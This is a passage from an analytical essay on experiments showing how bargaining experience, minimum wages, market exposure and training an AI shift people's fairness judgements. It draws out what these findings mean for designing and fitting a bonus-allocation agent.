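fair claim = −0.397 + 0.9999 × last claim

If one group's final claim was one ticket higher than another's, the claim it called fair was typically one ticket higher too. Final claims accounted for 73 percent of the variation between groups in what they called fair (R² = 0.73).

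The relationship is much weaker for individuals. Across the 252 students, the slope was 0.64 and the R² was 0.14. People with nearly the same experience could disagree widely about what was fair. In one group that had practised at the equal split, the standard deviation was 0.40 tickets for the last claims as player I but 1.74 for the fair claims. The median fairness judgement could therefore settle on what the rule gives while many people living under the rule still disagree, and a designer who tracks only the median would miss this.

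The experimenters didn't ask the students what was fair before they played, so the experiment can't show that any individual student's view changed, but comparing groups gives better evidence. When the marker was on screen, groups that had practised with equal-split robots called an average of 6.24 tickets fair for player I, while those that had practised with utilitarian robots called an average of 8.33 fair. The robots' program was the only planned difference between these groups. Unless they happened to differ from the start, the program affected what they later called fair.

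The robots' divisions differed by 5.8 tickets for player I, and the fairness judgements differed by 2.1, or 36 percent as much. This does not mean that a = 0.36 in the formal model, because subjects played 40 games against people between playing the robots and judging fairness. Most of the effect probably came through those games, since the judgements were much closer to the divisions reached by the end of play than to the robots' divisions.

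In nine of the ten groups that had practised at the equal split, the amount the median student called fair for player I was smaller than the amount player I was claiming in the last two games. This may be because the equal split kept some of its appeal, or because the students answered with the whole session in mind.

It's also unclear how much the word "fair" meant to the students. A later question asked whether people ought to "play fair" in this sort of situation, or whether it was acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one had. Only 89 students, about 35 percent, said people ought to play fair. Most students thus named a fair amount without thinking that anyone had a duty to stick to it. Some may have meant little more than "usual in this game", which would make their answers partly fairness expectations. The answers don't establish that the division had become a fairness norm either,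 since a norm also requires people to believe that others think they should follow it.

The most plausible account is that the robots set the students' first expectations, the payoffs determined whether those expectations lasted once the students bargained with other people, and the students' views of what was fair then followed the outcome. This all took about half an hour, which makes it less likely that the students had reconsidered their principles. Whether agreement formed in this way has any moral weight is a separate question. Views formed so quickly might also fade just as quickly outside the laboratory.

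### Fairness as a convention

Binmore and colleagues suggest they may have learned something about where fairness norms come from. They think social norms shape what people do, but that people won't follow a norm for long if they would gain by departing from it.

In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) gives a broader version of this theory. People who live together play a repeated game with a huge number of efficient equilibria, and he argues that fairness norms evolved to select one. A rule about which side of the road to drive on also selects an equilibrium, but in bargaining people disagree about which one they would like. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), Binmore thinks that conventions survive if they are stable, and that efficient ones tend to spread through imitation and competition between groups. Fairness then decides among those that remain. In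 his account, people judge what is fair by implicitly working out what they would agree to if they didn't know which person in the bargain they would be.

Under the theory, behaviour that doesn't look selfish can also last. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, shows this with a small version of the ultimatum game in which a proposer divides 4 euros. She can offer 2, which the responder always accepts, or offer 1 and keep 3, which the responder may reject. If a fraction q of responders reject the low offer, it earns her 3(1 − q) euros on average, so the equal offer pays better whenever q is above one third.

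Suppose 90 percent of proposers make the equal offer and 90 percent of responders reject the low one. A proposer who switches to the low offer earns 30 cents on average instead of 2 euros. A responder who starts accepting low offers gains only 10 cents on average, because she rarely gets one. Proposers therefore learn to make equal offers much faster than responders learn to accept low ones. Once every offer is equal, responders lose no money by being willing to reject a low one, so the fair division can persist among people who care only about money.

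Binmore interprets public goods games in the same way. In these games, people can pay into a pot that benefits the whole group. Andreozzi recounts that contributions start high and fall to almost nothing over repeated rounds, but stay high if players can punish those who don't contribute. In Binmore's view, people arrive with a cooperative norm and keep following it only where they can be punished for breaking it.

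### The case for stable preferences

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, reply to a different critique by Binmore and Avner Shaked, but their argument also bears on the Michigan experiment. They argue that the same mix of people can produce fairly equal outcomes in the ultimatum game and very unequal ones in other games. If several proposers compete to make a deal with one responder, their model implies that the responder gets everything, however much the players dislike inequality. An experiment in four countries found roughly this contrast. A move towards what selfish players would do therefore does not by itself show that people have stopped caring about equality.

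Fehr and Schmidt also object that Binmore and Shaked never specify which norms people have or how a situation triggers one. Any division can be an equilibrium of the ultimatum game, so one can always find a norm that fits the result afterwards. Fehr and Schmidt consider it an advantage of their own model that it could be proved wrong.

This objection is weaker against the Michigan experiment, where the equilibria could be calculated. Two of the four divisions lay outside the equilibrium range, and those two failed. The objection does apply inside the range, because the theory's only explanation for one group ending at 6.35 and another at 9.30 is that they started in different places and adjusted differently.

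Other evidence is harder to fit into Binmore's account. In public goods games, many people start contributing again when experimenters put them into new groups after cooperation has collapsed. This would be surprising if they had simply learned that contributing doesn't pay. Supporters of stable preferences say many people will contribute as long as others do, and a new group gives them reason to hope that others will. Andreozzi answers that contributing for a few rounds costs so little that people have hardly any incentive to unlearn it. He also cites an experiment in which many people appeared to match the contributions of computers that they knew were choosing at random, which the experimenters attributed to confusion about the game.

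Binmore's theory also faces theoretical objections. *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006) denies that moral rules are solutions to a bargaining problem and argues that evolution has given people emotions that lead them to embrace prosocial behaviour. Seabright, in *The evolution of fairness norms*, questions Binmore's assumption that people have purely self-regarding preferences. Such people would have cooperated only if early human groups were good at detecting free riders. But in a group that could reliably enforce cooperation, a sense of justice would have given nobody an advantage, so it is hard to see why it evolved.

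The fairness answers seem to favour Binmore, at least against the simplest form of the Fehr–Schmidt model. If everyone always compares outcomes with an equal split, students in all groups should have called about the same division fair. A defender of stable preferences could reply that the students were describing what was reasonable between two people with unequal bargaining power, and would still have preferred equality where bargaining power did not matter. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, raise a similar problem for bargaining experiments in general. An equal split may be common because people like equality or because it's an obvious point to coordinate on. A precedent may also affect both what people think is right and what they expect.

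An allocation agent also differs from the Michigan robots in that it divides the resource itself. The equal split collapsed there because player I could claim more and often get it, but someone whose share is set by an agent may have no such option. An unstable division could then last for as long as the agent enforces it, though people who could do better by bargaining might respond in other ways, such as looking for another job. If fairness judgements follow whatever division people live with, they should move towards the agent's rule even when the division is unstable. If preferences are fixed, people should return to their old behaviour once the agent is gone. Testing this requires an experiment that enforces a rule and later removes it, as Falk, Fehr and Zehnder did with a minimum wage.

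## A minimum wage imposed and removed: Falk, Fehr and Zehnder, 2006

The Michigan students could bargain for a different division from the one the robots had taught them. A minimum wage leaves less room for bargaining, because nobody may agree to a lower wage. In *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006) imposed a minimum wage on a laboratory labour market and, in half of their sessions, later removed it. They measured its effect on reservation wages, the lowest wages at which workers will take a job.

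### Six firms, eighteen workers and a floor of 220

The participants were 240 students in Zurich, split into ten sessions of 24. In each session, six students played firms and eighteen played workers. Every period, the computer matched each firm with three workers. The firm chose a single wage and offered it to as many of the three as it liked. Its revenue was 390 points with one worker, 740 with two and 1,000 with three, and it kept whatever it did not pay in wages. A worker who refused an offer earned nothing that period. Participants received one Swiss franc, then about 80 US cents, for every 150 points.

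Before seeing an offer, each worker entered the lowest wage she would accept, and the computer then accepted or refused the offer for her. Falk and colleagues therefore had an exact threshold for every worker in every period. Firms never saw these thresholds, and workers and firms were rematched each period, so a worker had little to gain from entering a higher wage than she would really accept.

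Each session had fifteen periods with a wage floor of 220 and fifteen without. Five sessions began without the floor and five began with it. If a firm and its three workers shared 1,000 points equally, each would get 250, so the floor was a little below an equal split. If everyone were purely selfish, firms would offer almost nothing without the floor and exactly 220 with it.

In the sessions that began without a minimum wage, firms paid 188 on average. The mean reservation wage was 145, and 91 percent of reservation wages were below 220. Once 220 became the legal minimum, 49 percent of reservation wages were above it. A designer relying on the earlier answers could have expected a wage of 220 to satisfy nearly everyone.

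Average wages rose to 238, and only 7 percent of wages were exactly at the floor. Firms had a good reason to pay more than the floor, because given the workers' thresholds, the most profitable wage averaged 233 with the floor, compared with 177 without it.

### What remained after the floor was gone

In the sessions that began with the minimum wage, firms also paid 238 on average while it was in force. The table compares these groups after it was removed with the groups that had not yet had one.

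| | Before any floor | After the floor's removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average wage paid | 188 | 213 |
| Mean reservation wage | 145 | 157 |
| Median reservation wage | 150 | 200 |
| Reservation wages of 200 or more | 28% | 52% |
| Reservation wages of 220 or more | 9% | 23% |
| Reservation wages below 30 | 10% | 17% |

Removing the minimum wage undid only about half of the rise in wages. The mean reservation wage fell much further, from about 223 to 157, and chance could explain the remaining gap of 12 points. But when Falk and colleagues compared median reservation wages for each period and session, the medians were 27 points higher in groups that had previously had a minimum wage, a statistically significant difference.

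The mean and the median differ because the answers spread out in both directions. More workers insisted on 200 or more, but more also accepted almost any wage. Perhaps some still held out for the old minimum wage, while others had learned that refusing an offer costs money.

The workers' thresholds may not fully explain why wages stayed high. After the floor was removed, the most profitable wage averaged 184, only 7 points more than before it was introduced, or 20 points more if one compares medians. The wages firms paid rose by 26 points over the same period. Firms may also have got used to paying more, but nobody asked them what they thought was fair.

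Timing also weakens the comparison, because the periods before any floor were the first fifteen of a session and the periods after its removal were the last fifteen. Workers might have changed their thresholds with experience even without a floor. A group that played all thirty periods without a floor would have settled this, but the experiment had no such group.

### Why standard models predict a full return

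In the Fehr–Schmidt model, utility depends only on what people end up with. A worker with fixed α and β should therefore respond the same way to the same payoffs, whether or not there used to be a minimum wage.

The model does not easily explain even the reservation wages workers set before there was a minimum wage. Suppose a worker compares her earnings with her firm's, the wage is 150, and the other two workers accept it. If she accepts too, the firm keeps 550 and she is 400 behind. If she refuses, the firm keeps 440 and she earns nothing, so she is 440 behind. Refusing leaves her poorer and further behind the firm, yet 28 percent of reservation wages were 200 or more. She has a better reason to refuse if she expects the others to refuse too, since the firm then gets nothing. But that reason disappears at a wage of 195, where she and the firm would earn the same if she alone accepted. Many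 workers seem to have had an idea of a proper wage that this comparison of payoffs leaves out.

Other models also account for people's intentions. In an experiment that Falk and colleagues describe, a proposer could split 10 dollars in only two ways. Responders rejected a 2-dollar offer 44 percent of the time when the alternative was an even split, but only 9 percent of the time when it was to offer nothing. Similarly, a firm that pays 220 looks generous only if it could have paid less. This can explain why so many workers wanted more than 220 under the minimum wage.

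Firms' intentions can't explain why the effect on reservation wages lasted after the minimum wage was removed. Once the minimum is gone, a firm that pays 220 is again choosing to do so, and workers should judge it as they would have before. Models based on intentions therefore predict that reservation wages will be the same before a minimum wage is introduced and after it is removed, and so do models based on outcomes.

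In the formal model's terms, the workers' responses had memory, because their distribution without a wage floor depended on whether there had been a floor before. The experiment ended after fifteen periods without the floor, so the memory might have faded with more time.

### A suggestion instead of a rule

An enforced floor prevents low wages, but people can also infer from it that somebody considers 220 a suitable minimum. To study this second effect, Falk and colleagues ran two more sessions in which they announced 220 as a guideline that firms were free to ignore. As in the introduction sessions, the first fifteen periods had neither a floor nor a guideline.

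The guideline raised the mean reservation wage from 115 to 154 and the average wage from 175 to 206. The enforced floor raised the average wage by 50 points, compared with 31 under the guideline. Much of a minimum wage's effect on wages may therefore come from its role as advice about what to pay.

But hardly any worker asked for more than 220 under the guideline, while about half did under the floor. This may be because workers care about a firm's intentions. A firm that chooses to pay the recommended wage is being fair voluntarily, so a worker can be content with that wage. When the law requires the same wage, a firm has to pay more to show goodwill.

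There were only two sessions, and these workers had lower reservation wages than the others from the start. Falk and colleagues also never withdrew the guideline, so it is unknown whether a suggestion's effects last as long as those of an enforced rule.

### Anchors, hints and entitlements

Falk and colleagues speculate that workers got used to high wages under the minimum wage, came to feel entitled to them, and defended that entitlement after the minimum wage was removed. At least two other explanations are possible.

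The number 220 could have worked as an anchor, a figure that influences people's answers because they have it in mind. Falk and colleagues cite research in which arbitrary anchors strongly affected the prices people demanded. Anchoring would explain why reservation wages moved up towards 220 under the guideline, and it might explain why some stayed there after the floor was removed. It does not explain why the enforced floor pushed so many workers' reservation wages above 220 when a guideline with the same number did not.

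The students may also have taken the number as a hint about what the experimenters considered fair. This explanation fits the guideline especially well, since a guideline is an explicit recommendation. It fits the removal less well, because students might have taken the end of the floor as a sign that the experimenters found lower wages acceptable. Pleasing the experimenters would also have cost the workers money. Without the floor, each extra point on a worker's threshold went with about half a point less in earnings, and a worker who turned down an average wage of 188 gave up roughly a dollar.

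Entitlement explains the lasting effect most directly, but it doesn't obviously explain why more workers accepted almost nothing. The experiment also didn't measure what anyone thought a fair wage would be, and a worker who refuses 190 may just expect to do better next period. A new experiment could separate anchoring from entitlement by announcing a minimum wage of 220 and cancelling it before anyone had earned a wage under it. Anchoring should still have an effect, but workers would be unlikely to feel entitled to wages they had never received.

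### Wage floors in Germany, Britain and Iowa

In January 2015 Germany introduced its first nationwide minimum wage, at 8.50 euros an hour. *The Causal Effects of the Minimum Wage Introduction in Germany* (Caliendo, Schröder and Wittbrodt, 2018) reports that about 10 to 14 percent of eligible workers had earned less than that the year before, and that the minimum wage affected the east much more than most of the west.

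*Great expectations* (Fedorets and Shupe, 2021) used these regional differences to estimate the minimum wage's effect on reservation wages. The data come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that asks people without a job what wage they would accept. Fedorets and Shupe compared answers from 2013 and 2014 with answers from 2015 to 2017, and checked whether the change was larger in regions where more workers had earned less than the new minimum.

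Reservation wages rose by about 16 percent at the tenth percentile. At the twentieth percentile they rose by 9 to 15 percent during the first two years, and at higher percentiles they did not change. By the third year the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Fedorets and Shupe think job seekers learned from their search, since people in the lowest quarter who raised their reservation wages became less likely to find work.

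The size of the effect is uncertain. In a 2018 working paper on the same reform and survey, Fedorets, Filatov and Shupe estimated an increase of only about 4 percent at the low end. Haanwinckel, in *Does Regional Variation in Wage Levels Identify the Effects of a National Minimum Wage?*, warns that designs based on regional exposure can mislead. The disappearance of the effect is also ambiguous, because the difference between regions would vanish if reservation wages later rose in the less affected regions too, even if nobody had returned to an earlier view.

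British evidence is weaker still. In *Minimum Wage Effects on Reservation Wages*, Sousounis and Lanot (2022) compared job seekers whose previous reservation wage was just below the new minimum with those whose reservation wage was just above it. They mention an increase of about 6 percent for the lower group in the introduction, but conclude in the abstract that any response was too small to detect in such variable data.

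Neither country removed its minimum wage, so these studies can't test the most surprising result from Zurich. A policy reversal in Johnson County, Iowa, comes closer to a test. The county raised its minimum wage from $7.25 to $10.10 in three steps, starting in November 2015. In the spring of 2017, after 17 months of higher minimums, the state abolished local minimum wages and the county's minimum fell back to $7.25.

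Huet-Vaughn and Piqueras (2023), in *The Asymmetric Effect of Wage Floors*, compared restaurant wages there with a weighted average of wages in similar counties. Wages rose by 6 to 7 percent under the higher minimum wage and did not fall after the repeal. From the first increase to the end of 2022, they were about 7.5 percent higher than in the comparison counties (p = 0.053).

Huet-Vaughn and Piqueras conclude that firms more likely kept wages high because reservation wages had risen than because they had discovered that better pay was profitable. If firms had made that discovery, companies with restaurants in Johnson County should also have raised pay at their restaurants elsewhere, but job advertisements showed no sign of this. However, the study did not measure reservation wages, and the county never fully withdrew its rule. After the repeal, the county publicly urged employers to keep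 to the old minimum and recommended further increases, much like the guideline in Zurich.

It may matter that the workers in Iowa and Zurich had received the higher wages. The German job seekers were unemployed when they answered, and some may only have heard about the minimum wage. If the lasting effect comes from entitlement, it should be stronger in people who have received the money. But this is only a guess, because the studies differ in many other ways.

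### Switching off an allocation agent

Like the Zurich minimum wage, an allocation agent can impose a division that the people affected did not choose, and its owner can later withdraw it. Suppose a company's agent has guaranteed assistants a third of every bonus, and the company then lets teams negotiate again. If assistants respond like the Zurich workers, many will refuse offers they would once have accepted. A survey taken then would not show the views they held before the agent arrived. A designer who switches the agent off to test whether it changed people's views could also find that those views barely move afterward, even if the agent had changed them.

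The guideline sessions suggest that an agent can influence what people accept without enforcing anything. If it only recommends a third and managers can overrule it, assistants may still treat a third as the least they should accept. Making the agent advisory may therefore protect managers' freedom to decide, but the data designers use to refit it may still be shaped by its recommendations.

The comparison is limited because Falk and colleagues chose the minimum wage of 220 themselves and did not fit it to anyone's views. They also allowed higher wages and let workers refuse any offer, whereas an agent may set an exact share that nobody can refuse. In that case, designers could not observe reservation wages and would have to ask people directly what they consider fair.

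The minimum wage also benefited the workers whose reservation wages the experiment measured, so it is unclear whether people who get less under a rule would keep their lower expectations after its removal or quickly return to asking for more. Because the Zurich workers earned the high wages themselves, the experiment can't show whether just seeing others receive them would have been enough to raise reservation wages. Herz and Taubinsky studied something closer to that.

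## Fairness views after market experience: Herz and Taubinsky, 2018

The workers in the Zurich minimum-wage experiment had earned the higher wages themselves, under a minimum the experimenters announced. People might also change their standards just by getting used to the going rate, without any authority telling them what is appropriate. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, suggested this for prices, rents and wages. They called the terms people compare against the "reference transaction", and argued that terms people first see as unfair may in time become the reference.

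### What people compare a price with

Kahneman and colleagues surveyed randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone in 1984 and 1985, asking them to rate the behaviour of imaginary firms. In one question, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for 15 dollars and raises the price to 20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82 percent called this unfair.

In another question, a photocopying shop pays its employee $9 an hour while similar shops have started hiring reliable workers at $7. Most respondents (83 percent) considered it unfair to cut the employee's wage to $7. In a version where the employee leaves and the owner pays a replacement $7, 27 percent of a separate group objected. People judged the same wage differently depending on whether the worker had earned more before.

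Kahneman and colleagues think a reference transaction matters because it is normal, whether or not it is just. They mention research suggesting something close to habituation, in which people eventually accept any stable state of affairs, at least in the sense that alternatives no longer come readily to mind. They also asked some respondents what fairness required and others what the firm would do, and got similar answers in several scenarios. They inferred that people adapt their views of fairness to what firms do.

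The surveys are weak evidence for that last step. What people thought was fair and what they expected firms to do would also be similar if people expected firms to behave fairly, and sometimes the two differed a lot. When a gardener's business was doing well, 25 percent thought it fair for him to replace his workers with cheaper ones or bargain their wages down, but 49 percent guessed that he would try to cut his labour costs. The surveys also did not follow anyone over time, so they couldn't show whether anyone's views changed.

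### Two markets, then the same game

In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky tested the hypothesis with three experiments and 444 participants, mostly students in Zurich. In the first, 150 people spent fifteen periods in one of two markets, then all played the same ultimatum game for another fifteen.

In every game, proposers offered responders part of 100 chips. A chip was worth three times as much to a proposer as to a responder, so an equal split of the money required giving the responder 75 chips. In one market, two proposers competed for one responder, who could accept at most one offer. Offers there averaged 78 chips. In the other market, one proposer made an offer to two responders, and if both accepted, the computer chose one at random. Offers there averaged 31 chips.

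In the ultimatum game that followed, one proposer faced one responder, with new pairs each period. Before seeing the offer, the responder entered the smallest number of chips she would accept, and the computer enforced it. In the first period, responders from the high-offer market demanded 49 chips on average, and those from the low-offer market demanded 36. In money, these minimums were worth about 24 percent and 16 percent of the total, respectively.

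Responders had no strategic reason to let the old market influence their thresholds, because proposers learned only whether the responder had accepted, and the pairs kept changing. In the minimum-wage experiment, by contrast, a worker's best choice could depend on what she thought other workers would do. Because responders were randomly assigned to markets, the markets probably caused the difference, although only 75 responders took part in this experiment. Responders also varied a great deal, and their earlier market accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in their first thresholds.

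Herz and Taubinsky write in their introduction that about half of the gap disappeared over the fifteen periods, which agrees with their estimated trend of 0.44 chips per period. Elsewhere they describe it as falling only slightly, from 13 chips to about 10. By either account, at least about half of the gap remained at the end.

Most of the narrowing seems to have come from the responders who had been treated well. Herz and Taubinsky's regressions imply that this group's thresholds averaged about 44 chips over all fifteen periods, compared with 49 at the start, while the other group's stayed at about 36. Responders who were used to low offers therefore did not quickly go back to asking for more. But every participant had been in one of the markets, so there is no neutral group to show how far each market changed what people would accept.

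Proposers soon adapted to the responders they faced. Over the fifteen periods, their offers varied with responders' past experience almost as strongly as responders' own thresholds did. An analyst who fits a rule to observed offers may therefore learn mainly what responders will accept. People also see these offers, which could help keep the changed standards in place.

### Seeing an outcome and earning it

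Responders in the first experiment who saw high offers also earned a lot. To separate the effects of seeing high offers and earning more, Herz and Taubinsky ran a role-switch experiment with 120 people and a full-information experiment with 174.

In the role-switch experiment, proposers and responders swapped roles after the market phase. Former proposers from the high-offer market had seen generous offers but kept little, while those from the low-offer market had seen low offers and earned well.

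In the full-information experiment, people kept their roles, but after every market period they learned the average offer and acceptance rate in both markets. The groups therefore had the same information about offers but very different earnings. The table shows what each group had seen and earned before its members set a threshold. Figures are shares of the money available, averaged over the market phase.

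| Experiment | Market and role in it | Offers seen | Own earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | High-offer, responder | 57% | 62% |
| First | Low-offer, responder | 14% | 7% |
| Role switch | High-offer, proposer | 58% | 19% |
| Role switch | Low-offer, proposer | 22% | 70% |
| Full information | High-offer, responder | 43% | 66% |
| Full information | Low-offer, responder | 43% | 7% |

A person's first threshold rose by about 2.6 chips when the offers she had seen were 10 percentage points higher, and by about 1.3 chips when her own earnings were 10 points higher. Herz and Taubinsky attribute 50 to 75 percent of the total effect of experience to observation and 25 to 50 percent to people's own payoffs.

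These proportions are rough. For the two groups in the first experiment, the estimates give about 11 chips for observation and 7 for earnings, together more than the 13 chips measured. When Herz and Taubinsky estimated both effects together, the effect of earnings was statistically significant only when they pooled all three experiments. But earnings had a significant effect within the full-information experiment, where everyone had the same information about offers.

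The effect of observation was significant until about the eighth period of the ultimatum game and then shrank, while the effect of earnings stayed fairly steady. This gives some support to the guess that a rule affects people's views of fairness for longer when they have received money under it.

If observation alone can change what people accept, publishing an allocation agent's decisions may affect people it has never served. Suppose a company's agent divides bonuses in one department and the company posts the results for everyone. Staff in other departments, who still negotiate their own shares, may start to hold out for more or settle for less. Herz and Taubinsky similarly expect that telling buyers or workers about other people's prices or wages will change what they find acceptable and make fairness norms more alike.

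Herz and Taubinsky also point out that a firm charging different prices has a reason to hide the differences from the customers who pay most and reveal them to those who pay least. The owner of an allocation agent could do the same by publishing the smallest awards and withholding the largest. It is uncertain how well this would work on real bystanders. Everyone in the full-information experiment was playing for money in one of the two markets and saw the figures for both markets fifteen times, whereas someone in another department may glance at a list once a year.

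### A moving reference point or a changing weight

Herz and Taubinsky favour two explanations, and both can be expressed with a variant of the Fehr–Schmidt model. Let r be the share of the money that a responder feels entitled to, and w the weight she puts on getting less than that. If she accepts c chips, she gets c units of money, the proposer gets 3(100 − c), and the total is 300 − 2c. She accepts if her gain is at least as large as her displeasure at the shortfall:

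c ≥ w(r(300 − 2c) − c)

Solving for c gives the smallest offer she will accept:

c = 300wr / (1 + w + 2wr)

The threshold rises with both r, the share a responder feels entitled to, and the weight w, so a difference in either could explain the results. If w is the same for everyone, the first-period thresholds imply that responders from the high-offer market felt entitled to about 60 percent of the money and those from the low-offer market to about 40 percent. If everyone felt entitled to half, the thresholds imply that w was 0.94 for responders from the high-offer market and 0.46 for those from the low-offer market.

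A changing weight could come from salience, or how much something stands out. The unfairness of a low offer may stand out more than the money after a run of generous offers, and less after a run of poor ones. People's fairness judgements could then be the same in both groups, with only their willingness to act on them differing. If the reference point moves instead, the judgements themselves have changed. The thresholds can't distinguish these cases, but researchers could ask people after each market what share they consider fair.

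For the moving reference point, Herz and Taubinsky also estimate how people combine their experiences. An equal split gets a weight of 0.54, the offers seen 0.33 and the person's own earnings 0.13. If an allocation agent gave everyone the same share R, in percent, the last two would coincide, and people would come to feel entitled to

50 + 0.46(R − 50)

This has the form of Case A in the formal model, with an anchor at 50 and a = 0.46. But R here is the average over all past periods, so a new rule would take time to have its full effect. Herz and Taubinsky assumed that the anchor was an equal split and estimated only its strength.

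Herz and Taubinsky reject what they call simple anchoring, in which a person starts from a number she has seen and does not adjust far enough away from it. They argue that this cannot explain why people's own earnings mattered in addition to the offers they had seen. This argument isn't conclusive, because people may also anchor on their past earnings. Responders also only accepted or refused offers in the markets, so they had not entered a figure there that they could repeat in the ultimatum game.

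Their best evidence comes from the market phase of the full-information experiment. Learning about high offers elsewhere did not raise offers in the low-offer market, and learning about low offers did not lower them in the high-offer market. Simple anchoring predicts both changes. The result is compatible with a change in fairness preferences, because such preferences have little effect on behaviour under competition. As Fehr and Schmidt explain, a responder who refuses a poor offer can't prevent an unequal outcome if a rival accepts it.

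Getting used to a certain income does not fully explain the result. If it did, responders from the high-offer market should have found it more painful to end up with nothing, and should have accepted lower offers. Expectations are harder to rule out. People who assume that the future will resemble the past may refuse offers that disappoint them, and Herz and Taubinsky acknowledge that this could explain part of the observation effect. Some of the 36 percent may therefore reflect fairness expectations rather than fairness judgements.

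### An illustration of an outdated α

The next figures are only an illustration, because the chips in the experiment had unequal values and the thresholds do not carry over directly to the standard ultimatum game. Suppose a company's assistants have been getting small bonuses for years. Its analysts find that they refuse anything below 25 percent in an ultimatum game, and estimate α = 0.5. The company then pays generous bonuses for a while, and the threshold rises by 36 percent, from 25 percent to 34. Solving the Fehr–Schmidt threshold formula for α gives

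α = s / (1 − 2s) = 0.34 / 0.32 ≈ 1.06

The threshold has risen by about a third, but α has more than doubled because it grows without limit as the threshold approaches one half. With the new α, the utility of a 25 percent share is 0.25 − 1.06 × 0.5 = −0.28, so a typical assistant would now refuse a share that was just acceptable under the old α. If half of the rise later wears off, the threshold falls to 29.5 percent and α to about 0.72, so the estimate depends on when the analysts measure it.

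An agent that only makes offers would soon run into refusals. If its decisions are final, the company might keep using the old α without noticing that it no longer describes the staff.

Refitting α would reproduce the 34 percent threshold but could misidentify its cause, because the formula keeps the reference point fixed. The threshold would also be 34 percent if α were still 0.5 and the assistants now considered 68 percent fair instead of 50. In the model, accepting 34 percent would then be worth 0.34 − 0.5 × 2 × (0.68 − 0.34) = 0, the same as refusing. An agent meant to give assistants the share they consider fair should pay 50 percent if only α has risen, but 68 percent if the share they consider fair has risen instead.

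## People who train or face an AI in experiments on fair treatment

Herz and Taubinsky's responders had no reason to think that anyone would build a rule from their answers. People who supply data for an allocation agent will often expect this, because the company tells them or they guess. If they answer differently as a result, the rule will be based on behaviour that the plan to build it has already changed.

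### Refusing money to train an AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) used the ultimatum game to test whether people respond to offers differently when their answers will train an AI. In the first experiment, 213 online participants each accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half of the offers were presented as coming from an AI and half as coming from another person. The experimenters told 110 randomly chosen participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

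The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of 1 to 3 dollars than the control group did (p = 0.01). The two groups treated offers of 4 to 6 dollars about the same. Neither group responded significantly differently to an AI's offers than to a person's.

These participants may have rejected low offers to get better ones for themselves later, since the later session would pay three times as large a share of their winnings. A second experiment therefore added 107 people who learned that only other participants would face the AI. They also rejected more low offers than the 101 people in the control group (p < 0.001), and about as many as the 127 people who were training the AI for themselves (p = 0.69). This time both training groups also rejected more of the better offers, apparently because they were less willing to accept 4 dollars.

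The paper shows acceptance rates only in graphs, but its test statistics allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. For low offers, the gap between the training and control groups was about 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how much acceptance rates varied from person to person) in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second, so the groups overlapped a great deal.

Refusing an offer also cost participants very little. They received 5 percent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down 3 dollars cost them 15 cents if the computer picked that round, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might give up less when the stakes are higher.

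### After the training ends

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments of this kind. Participants again changed their answers when they thought they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. The experimenters then invited them to play again and told them their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI earlier kept giving the changed answers.

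Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If anything, the participants had got used to refusing, not to a rule, since they had not lived under one. But they may instead have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers, or doubted that the training was really over.

It is also unclear why participants changed their behaviour in the first place. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, the results were much the same when participants learned that nobody in the study would ever face the AI, so refusing could not have improved any participant's later offers. Kool suggests in WashU's news release *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, which gives roughly 200 to 300 participants for each of the five experiments, that the situation may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. In the 2023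 experiments, the webcam picture, which the control group never saw, may also have made people feel watched.

In the three experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to answer offers rather than make them, and they would make offers to it in a later session. To earn as much as possible, they should have accepted low offers, because they would get the money and also teach the AI to accept low offers from them later. But participants still rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation. That seems plausible, though a person could also decide after deliberating that she does not want to teach an AI to accept bad offers.

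Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* that people who knew their choices would train an algorithm, and so affect a future generation's payoffs, chose more equal splits only if the algorithm might later harm them personally. Treiman and colleagues found an effect on people's choices even without this risk.

The choice of game may explain the difference. Klockmann and colleagues used dictator games, in which behaving more fairly means giving money away. A responder who rejects a low offer in an ultimatum game also gives up money, but she leaves the proposer with nothing, and she may enjoy that whether or not an AI learns from it.

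### Fitting a rule to these answers

Imagine that a company's assistants normally refuse anything below 25 percent in an ultimatum game, which gives an α of 0.5. The analysts announce that the answers will train the company's bonus agent, and the assistants start refusing anything below 30 percent. The Fehr–Schmidt threshold formula now gives

α = 0.30 / (1 − 0.60) = 0.75

Because of the announcement, the estimate is 50% larger than it would otherwise have been, before the agent has divided any bonuses. People's behaviour has changed in response to the news that a rule will be used, whereas in the formal model their views respond to the rule in use.

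If the effect of the announcement wears off after launch and the assistants go back to normal, a new estimate will give 0.5. The company may then wrongly conclude that living with the agent has made its staff more tolerant of inequality. If the change in their behavior persists, as it did in the 2024 experiments, the new estimate will be 0.75 again, and the company will see no change even though collecting the data has changed how its assistants respond to offers.

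A comparison group that played without being told about the agent would show how much the announcement mattered. But if the company later used that group's answers for the agent too, it would have hidden from those players what their answers were for.

Designers also can't assume that the distortion always favours equality. Treiman told WashU that other people might have different agendas when they train an AI. For example, team leaders who know their offers will train the bonus agent have a reason to offer less than usual. Votes on a redistribution rule are different because voters are openly asked to influence the rule, but survey answers can be strategic too.

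### Refusals and fairness judgements

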